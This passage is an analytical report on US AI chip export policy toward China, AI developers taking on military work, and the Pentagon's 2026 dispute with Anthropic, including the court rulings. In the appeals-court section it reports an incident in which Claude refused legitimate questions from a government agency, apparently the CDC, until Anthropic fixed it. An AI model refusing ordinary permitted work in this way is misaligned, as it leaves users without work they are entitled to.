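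Nvidia told investors in 2022 that the government was limiting its chip exports to China to address the risk of a "military end use", according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*. Nvidia then designed slower chips that fell just below the performance limits. In October 2023 the government tightened the limits to cover those chips too, and Nvidia responded with the H20, an even weaker chip made for China.

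The 2022 controls were probably the work of officials and researchers who worried about China's military and imposed a cost on a company that could not stop them. A sceptic could argue that a different group of companies captured the policy, because the commission had industry members and Coefficient Giving, the foundation that funded the think tank CSET, had also given OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. But in October 2022 OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT and Anthropic had no product on sale, so neither had much business for the controls to protect.

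### How the limits loosened

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended the licence requirement to the whole world. Nvidia had called export controls "misguided", and a trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed stricter ones. In May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. As a result, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules*, data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent the computing power of chips they were not allowed to buy.

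In April 2025 the new administration extended the controls to Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then met Trump and other policymakers, and in July he announced that the government had promised Nvidia licences to resume H20 sales. RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the reversal by calling the controls a "negotiating chip". Either Huang's lobbying or the trade talks with Beijing could have caused the reversal.

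Defenders of the decision to reverse the H20 ban pointed out that the chip was much weaker than the best American chips. Moolenaar, who had supported the ban, thought the H20 should instead be compared with the best chip China could make in large numbers, which the H20 clearly beat. He proposed a limit on the performance of exported chips that would rise as Chinese chips improved and stay only slightly ahead of them.

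Nvidia had an ally in David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who argued that having Chinese AI systems run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own. Huang had made much the same argument, so either man could have influenced the other, or both could have held this view from the start.

Some members of Congress wanted to take the decision away from the administration. The GAIN AI Act, a bill championed by Republican senator Jim Banks, would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before chipmakers could sell them to China. In 2025, its supporters tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, backed by the White House, to remove it. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. This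 is the best evidence in this sequence of events that a company stopped a security measure, though Nvidia might have failed without the White House's support.

On 8 December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reports that Trump said the sales would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, both Democrats, demanded the government's assessment of the chips' military potential. Meeks pointed out that the Justice Department had recently described H200 chips as "integral to modern military applications."

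Trump's argument works only if Chinese chipmakers can make more chips than they can sell. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, each imported H200 adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei, and Moolenaar's production figures suggest this was the case in 2025. Sacks's version is stronger in the long term, because developers who build on Nvidia's software find it hard to switch. But it depends on Beijing letting Chinese companies buy the chips, and by January 2026 Sacks was saying that China was rejecting them.

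The licensing rule took effect on 15 January 2026. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency moved the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. An exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- sales to China will not delay any American customer's order;
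- the chips sent to China will have at most half the total computing power of the same chips sold in the United States;
- the buyer is not a military user and will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory will test each shipment in the United States.

The first condition is close to the priority for American customers that Banks had wanted. Nvidia had kept that priority out of the law, but weeks later it faced a version of it in a rule, which, unlike a law, the Commerce Department can change at any time.

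### What the government charges

The Trump administration has twice asked for a share of the revenue from chip sales to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the newly licensed chips there. Moolenaar warned against a precedent that "incentivizes the government to grant licenses", according to Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025). Critics also doubted that the deal was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

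Trump announced a 25 percent share for the H200. The charge comes from a proclamation published in the Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which imposes a 25 percent duty on the value of certain imported chips. The duty took effect on the same day as the January licensing rule and, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), uses the same performance thresholds. Mint (2026) instead attributes a share of around 15 to 20 percent to the licensing rule, but that rule contains no fee.

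An import duty can raise money from chip exports to China because the chips pass through the United States first. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes them and ships them there, the laboratory tests them, the government collects the duty, and Nvidia sends them on. Importers who re-export goods can often claim the duty back, but the proclamation rules that out. It also exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses, so the duty falls mainly on chips going abroad.

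Stigler's question about the choice of instrument applies to this duty. Trump's official reason for it was that the United States depends too heavily on foreign-made chips, but a tariff meant to fix that would fall on the chips Americans use, and this one exempts them. The duty also doesn't fit his reason for allowing the H200 sales, because it makes the H200 more expensive and Huawei's chips more attractive. The laboratory tests have a security purpose, but a laboratory in Taiwan could do them. The design makes most sense as a way to raise money, and the White House had defended the August deal partly as a novel way of "raising historic revenue".

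Suppose a company sells $10 billion of licensed chips to China. The table shows how that revenue is split before the company pays production costs and ordinary taxes.

| Arrangement | Treasury receives | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No licence | $0 | $0 |
| 15 percent of revenue (August 2025 deal) | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| 25 percent duty, chips declared at their full sale price | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
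| 25 percent duty, chips declared at $8 billion | $2.0 billion | $8.0 billion |

The last row is there because a duty applies to the value the importer declares at the border, which may be lower than the final price. The company may also pass part of the duty on to its Chinese customers.

Under an ordinary licensing system, the government loses only the tax on the company's profits when it refuses a sale. Under the 25 percent duty, it would also lose up to $2.5 billion by refusing this one. Larger orders bring both more revenue and more military danger, so the government gains the most money from approving the riskiest orders. Still, $2.5 billion is about 0.05 percent of what the federal government collects in a year. That is probably too little to change a decision by itself, but it gives a president who already wants to approve the sales a financial benefit to point to.

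### Sales and policy in late 2026

The US government approved many more chips for export to China than China received. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November 2026. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the government approved 879,868. More than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, including Tencent and Alibaba. That is hard to reconcile with strict security screening, although being on the list doesn't prove that a company would give the chips to the military.

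By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the duty was collected on the full price of all these chips, the Treasury received $600 million. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why. Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

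In October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Investigators were already looking into whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with her and resigned on 12 November. Beijing denied trying to spy on him. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

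The forecast of soft nationalization ranked choosing a company's executives among the strongest forms of government control over management. Trump came close to doing that here, but on behalf of the most vocal advocate of selling to China. He also said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia, as it had in Intel.

Other parts of the government were acting against Nvidia. Bessent complained that the company had not yet explained its compliance with the export rules. A rule that took effect on 19 November closed much of the gap the diffusion rule had left. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more computing power than about 750 H200s provide. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception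 for American-owned buyers, and it formally repeals the diffusion rule.

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia while Huang was out, replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, controls cost Nvidia much less during a shortage than when it has chips to spare.

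By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the defence bill. One would restrict sales of the most powerful chips to China, another would require location tracking on some chips, and the third would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the package. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would find the package hard to veto because he wants its military spending.

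### Who moved the policy

Nvidia got much of what it asked for on chip exports, but it did not control the policy. It won H20 sales, the removal of the GAIN AI Act and H200 sales. It also asked to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips, but the Trump administration never agreed, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports. The government approved only about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and other companies applied to ship, took a share of the money, and in November 2026 restricted sales to foreign data centres that served Chinese customers.

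Another explanation is that the government was selling permission to export. This would account for the two charges, especially the odd design of the duty, but not for the refusals. A government that mainly wanted revenue would have licensed Blackwell chips, which are worth more, and approved more of the 3.4 million.

Chip export policy toward China is best explained as a fight between two coalitions of officials and companies. Nvidia and Sacks wanted to sell chips to China, and Trump usually agreed with them. Members of Congress from both parties, some security officials, and Anthropic opposed them. In its announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security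 Council. Agencies rarely say that somebody else wrote their rules, so the wording is evidence of the split. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), also took it as a sign of disagreement between departments.

The coalitions shifted, though. Bessent described the controls as a bargaining tool in 2025, but his department directed a much stricter rule in 2026. In December 2026, Huang told senators that the best chips should go to American companies first, the idea behind the bill Nvidia had fought a year earlier.

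Anthropic's place in the second coalition is equally consistent with concern about national security and with commercial self-interest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. The controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic. Anthropic sells no chips, so it loses no sales under the controls. Its response to a control that improved security but cost it money would be better evidence of its motives. Anthropic's influence is harder to trace than Nvidia's. Transformer finds that the Biden administration's approach reflected Anthropic's worldview, but the administration could have reached the same view through the commission and the think tanks.

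### The five tests

A government commission, officials and think-tank researchers proposed the 2022 export controls, and Nvidia, which stood to lose the most, opposed them. Nvidia asked for the 2025 relaxation before the government granted it. Judged by who proposed each change, the evidence points away from industry capture in 2022 and toward it in 2025.

Nvidia gained sales when the export controls were relaxed, and the Treasury gained revenue. If the critics are right about the chips' military value, the change made the American public less secure. The duty is a cost to Nvidia or its Chinese customers, and a government fully controlled by Nvidia would not have imposed it.

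Nvidia won the open conflicts in which Trump took its side and lost the others. It could not prevent the April 2025 ban, but got it reversed within three months, and it never got permission for Blackwell sales. Companies also did best on state AI laws when one sympathetic official could decide.

The refusal test is of little use here because the government was not ordering Nvidia to sell. If Nvidia had refused to give the government a share of the revenue, it would probably have lost the licence. Nvidia stopped shipping to China in November 2026 with no reported penalty, which is weak evidence that the government had not enlisted it.

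The ban on selling China the most advanced chips has lasted since 2022, under two presidents and against the wishes of Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies. The permissions Nvidia won have been less durable: its H200 licences came under threat in Congress within a year, even though the president who granted them was still in office and still supported Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

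## How AI developers became military suppliers, 2024–2025

Unlike Nvidia, which has fought with the government over chip exports for years, the leading AI developers hardly disagreed in public with the Defense Department over military work during 2024 and 2025. At the start of 2024, OpenAI, Meta and Google all had rules against military or weapons uses of their AI. Within fourteen months, all three had loosened them. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each.

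Google adopted its rule after an earlier attempt to supply the military. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that brought AI into battlefield systems. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts that Google did not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance. Palantir took over the Maven work.

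### OpenAI drops its ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that a rewrite had removed the military example. The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and still listed developing or using weapons as a kind of harm. This wording barred an army from using ChatGPT to design a missile, but probably allowed using it to plan a supply convoy. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI, told The Intercept that it would be disingenuous for a company to support warfighting systems while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons.

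OpenAI first said it had changed its policy to make it clearer and more readable. It then said it also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said the company was already working with DARPA and that the old policy had left it unclear whether such projects were allowed. OpenAI therefore seems to have changed its rules to fit work it had already chosen.

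Some officials were already interested. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, which relies on WIRED's unnamed sources, the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft as early as 2023. But in November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said most available systems were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. The government therefore does not seem to have been pressing a reluctant supplier.

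OpenAI then sought Pentagon work through a partnership with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy from private companies quickly (Lazzaro, 2024). On 24 October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum meant to "galvanize" the government's adoption of AI (Miller and Lennett, 2024). In a statement the same day, OpenAI (2024) kept its ban on weapons, promised a formal review of each proposed security use, and said that American companies and the government could together set the norms for military AI.

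### Meta and Anthropic follow

Meta lets anyone download its Llama models, but its acceptable use policy had ruled out military work. In November 2024 it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) lists 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Oracle was using Llama to help technicians diagnose faults in aircraft. Scale AI was adapting it for work much closer to combat, such as planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses.

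Meta gives Llama away, so it was not selling the model to the Pentagon. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, argued that the world would settle on one open standard for AI, as it had with the Linux operating system, and that the standard should be American rather than Chinese. Fortune (2024) interpreted his post mainly as a defence of Meta's strategy of releasing its models openly. Gizmodo linked the announcement to news that China's military had adapted Llama, which gave critics of open release a good argument. If American forces also depended on Llama, Congress would find it harder to restrict such releases. Meta's interest in avoiding restrictions fits the capture reading, although it doesn't establish that the company changed any government rule.

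Three days after Meta's announcement, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business said that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Anthropic's Claude models inside Palantir's software. Palantir hosted the models on a network accredited for classified data. Anthropic and Palantir listed uses such as finding patterns in large amounts of data and reviewing documents, and said officials would keep their authority over decisions. They did not disclose a price.

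All the executives quoted in the announcement of Anthropic's partnership with Palantir and Amazon worked for the three companies, and the one from Anthropic was its head of sales. According to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), companies that have already mastered government contracting have an advantage. Anthropic avoided years of accreditation by going through one of them.

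Anthropic's terms allowed lawful analysis of foreign intelligence and advance warning of military activity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and Palantir bring AI model Claude to US defense sector*. Anthropic kept its general bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance.

### Anduril and Google's pledge

In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to put its models into Anduril's defences against drones. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) calls the deal OpenAI's most significant push into defence up to that point. OpenAI would train models on Anduril's data so that the system could "detect, assess and respond to" attacks in real time, an aim quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). The companies presented the work as protecting soldiers, which let OpenAI reconcile the deal with its policy against using its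 technology to develop weapons.

Some OpenAI employees were not persuaded and asked how the company would stop anyone from using the technology against aircraft with people in them, according to The Decoder's summary of internal messages reviewed by the Washington Post. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer. The worry about crewed aircraft seems reasonable, because software that tracks a drone may need little change to track a helicopter. Unlike Google's employees in 2018, the OpenAI employees did not make their company give up military work.

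On 4 February 2025, Google removed its own 2018 pledge, which had ruled out technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, as well as surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In the announcement, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika cited a global competition for AI leadership. They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security", according to Fortune (2025). Google was using a milder form of the China-race argument to justify the change.

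Google acted two weeks after Trump's inauguration, so it may have been trying to please the new administration. That can't explain OpenAI's and Meta's changes, which came before the 2024 election.

### The agreements of mid-2025

Until mid-2025, AI companies had supplied the military mostly through intermediaries. The Pentagon then signed agreements directly with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of partly redacted contract papers that the outlet sued to obtain.

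Besides supplying software, all four companies agreed to comment on the department's strategy for adopting AI, brief it on where the technology was heading, and take part in simulated crises with officials. Google also agreed to inform the Pentagon about adversaries' AI tactics. In return, the companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats, and on the department's plans for buying AI. A supplier that helps shape its customer's strategy and sees its buying plans early can steer later purchases toward its own products.

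The companies would also forecast the dangers of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest, and that developers' forecasts have focused on risks that suit them, such as an arms race. She is right about the conflict. But only the companies can tell the Pentagon what an unreleased model will do, so it would need outside experts to check their forecasts rather than a ban on requesting them. The contracts are therefore good evidence that the companies had a way to influence policy, but weaker evidence that they had already used it.

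### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers in a new Executive Innovation Corps. Their task was to drive technological change in the Army. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) names them as Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI.

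This is the most literal enlistment in the period, since officers on duty follow orders. But the four volunteered, and the arrangement gave people with corporate ties a close view of the Army's needs. Meta, for example, was working with Anduril on wearable devices for American soldiers.

People also moved between companies and government, and from one company to another, through ordinary job changes. Michael Obadal left Anduril to become under secretary of the Army. Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, had run a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors. In the other direction, Christian Brose had directed the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee before becoming Anduril's strategy chief. OpenAI recruited its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, from Palantir. Such moves spread the shared outlook that Kwak describes, but they don't show whether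 it came from government or industry. Brose seems to have taken a Senate hawk's worries about China into industry.

### Whether money explains the turn

The agreements were small for companies of this size. OpenAI's could pay at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The table compares that yearly amount with company revenues, assuming the other agreements also ran for two years. "Annualised" revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

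| Company | Revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $5 billion (annualised, August 2025) | 2 percent |
| OpenAI | $6 billion (annualised, 2024), over $20 billion (2025) | 1.7 percent, falling to 0.5 percent |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | about $350 billion (2024) | 0.03 percent |

These shares are upper limits, because a ceiling is the most the Pentagon may pay. The sum probably mattered more to xAI, which earned far less than the others.

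Immediate revenue can't have been Google's reason for taking military work, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it was welcome but minor. But military work helped make Palantir profitable in 2022, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Expected revenue is a better explanation. Fortune (2024) calculated that the Pentagon awarded about $670 million in AI contracts to nearly 323 companies in the two years after ChatGPT's release, or roughly $2 million each. The four contract ceilings of 2025 add up to more than that $670 million. The Pentagon's budget is close to $1 trillion a year, and spending one percent of it on AI models would come to $10 billion, more than OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2024. A company could reasonably accept a small contract for the chance of larger ones, and for the security clearances and official trust that come with it.

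The companies gave other reasons, including patriotism and the defence of democracy. OpenAI has since attributed its change of approach to better AI, better safeguards and a more threatening world. Some of this is plausible, since chatbots in 2023 invented facts, which made them of little use to intelligence analysts. But better safeguards can't explain why OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in the same month that it said it only wanted to make its rules clearer.

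### Who was courting whom

The case that AI companies steer policy is strongest on procurement rules. In October 2024 Sankar published a manifesto calling for faster and less regulated defence purchasing. Anduril and Andreessen Horowitz made similar demands, and within months of taking office Trump ordered the Pentagon to streamline its buying. The Pentagon now favours a kind of agreement that avoids many of the usual purchasing requirements. One expert told Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that such agreements are also perfect for sweetheart deals. The magazine studied nine AI companies with defence interests and found that their spending on defence lobbying had grown from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Their donations to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024.

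U.S. officials wanted the military to work more closely with private companies long before 2024. On 10 September 2001, two years before Palantir existed, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained that his department's rules were driving businesses away and said it had to use the private sector's expertise. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper called on technology companies to work with the military on AI because of China's ambitions. The National Security Commission on AI asked for closer ties with commercial suppliers in 2021. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

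Some of these requests came from people with ties to both government and industry. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that Eric Schmidt, the commission's former chairman, founded a company in 2023 to build attack drones for Ukraine. Even so, the examples of Rumsfeld and Esper are enough to show that the demand did not start with today's AI developers.

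But a government does not enlist a company merely by asking for its help, and no government is known to have threatened a developer that declined military work in 2024 or 2025. The companies wrote their own usage policies and chose when to change them.

### The five tests

Both the government and the companies initiated the shift toward military work. Officials had asked for commercial AI for years, while OpenAI sought out contractors and Meta offered its models for free. The companies changed their positions much more than the government did. Google abandoned its 2018 pledge, whereas the Pentagon wanted roughly the same things in 2025 as it had in 2018. This is some evidence that the government influenced the companies, but competition and the prospect of revenue could explain the change equally well.

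The companies gained standing, access to military plans and the prospect of larger contracts, while the Pentagon gained tools and expertise it could not easily have built itself. Taxpayers paid for the work, and employees who had joined companies that banned military work lost that assurance. Whether the public became safer depends on how well the systems work, which the contract papers don't show.

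There was too little open conflict in these two years to show whether the companies or the government would have prevailed. The companies may have agreed with the Pentagon, feared it, or not yet received a request they would refuse. Secrecy also hides disputes. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes contract language from early 2026 that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft, and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that statement. If OpenAI's account is correct, the company won a dispute that the public would never have heard about without a lawsuit.

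The consequences of refusing are equally uncertain. Google decided to leave Maven in 2018, and the Pentagon still signed an agreement with it in 2025. But the military had less use for Google's AI in 2018, so Google's experience is a poor guide to what a frontier developer would face now. The persistence test can't yet distinguish between the readings either, because the companies still wanted the work at the end of 2025. Their interests diverged from the Pentagon's in 2026, when it demanded permission for ["all lawful uses"] of their models and Anthropic refused.

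## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses of Claude, which meant giving up limits that officials had accepted since 2024. Anthropic gave up all but two. The government then designated the company a risk to national security, and Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in the Northern District of California (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026) and lost in the D.C. Circuit (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026, which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The lawsuits made public internal government memos and emails between the two sides, so this dispute is easier to follow than the contracts of 2025.

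### The demand and the deadline

The military used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. According to Judge Rita Lin's order in the Northern District of California, its terms were looser than Anthropic's commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months with both bans in place, then cleared it for top-secret work.

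In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools, and officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei gave a different reason for each ban. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to act lawfully rules out less than it seems to. For example, if an agency may lawfully buy the location records of millions of people, it could use a model to build a profile of each person from records that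 few analysts could read in full.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a policy by directing officials to put "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services, under a heading that rejected "utopian idealism". Any concession to Anthropic would then have been an exception to his own directive. Both sides also argued in public, Amodei in a long essay and a New York Times interview, and Hegseth by saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

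Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the department's partners from working with it, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

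Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a food company that supplies army bases from using Claude in its accounting department.

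### Two laws on risky suppliers

On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations against Anthropic under two laws. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Claude from all their systems within 180 days, and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

The laws give officials similar powers but define the risk in different words. Lin quotes the older definition, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* quotes the newer one.

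| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on attacks through suppliers of military technology | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
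| Court that reviewed the designation | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (25 September) |

Anthropic had to sue twice because a company excluded under § 4713 takes its challenge directly to the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026).

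The § 3252 designation was based on a four-page memo by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. Pentagon regulations assign this kind of risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the official negotiating with Anthropic. In the memo, he called the company a "hostile party" and an unacceptable national security threat. Two days later, he emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

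### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, meaning the undisputed facts were enough for it to win them without a trial.

Lin held that § 3252 covers covert, hostile acts, such as hiding malicious code in a system, and not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. The government abandoned that claim after Anthropic explained that it cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but they conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's opaque AI model. That left only the officials' distrust of Anthropic, and Lin found no evidence that the company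 would sabotage anything.

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had rejected its terms without saying so publicly. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials had acted only after he rejected the terms.

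That reply has some force, but a contract dispute explains only why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude. It doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop too, or why Hegseth banned commercial dealings with Anthropic, which the government admitted no law authorised. Lin also ruled that officials had violated due process by acting before Anthropic could see and answer the accusations. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

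### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start, declining in April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the military gets AI during a war.

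In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. Much of the case depended on what "manipulate" means. Anthropic argued that because the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously", it must also refer to hostile conduct. The majority gave it the neutral meaning "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, a company manipulates a model by training it to refuse a task, even if it does so openly and for good reasons. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was involved.

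The majority relied on evidence of two incidents. In the first, Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Lin's order, the CDC was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that training can stop a model from doing legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic designed for different users.

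The second was a disagreement about whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Steptoe reports that the court relied on evidence that Anthropic had claimed the operation would violate its terms. In Lin's milder account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

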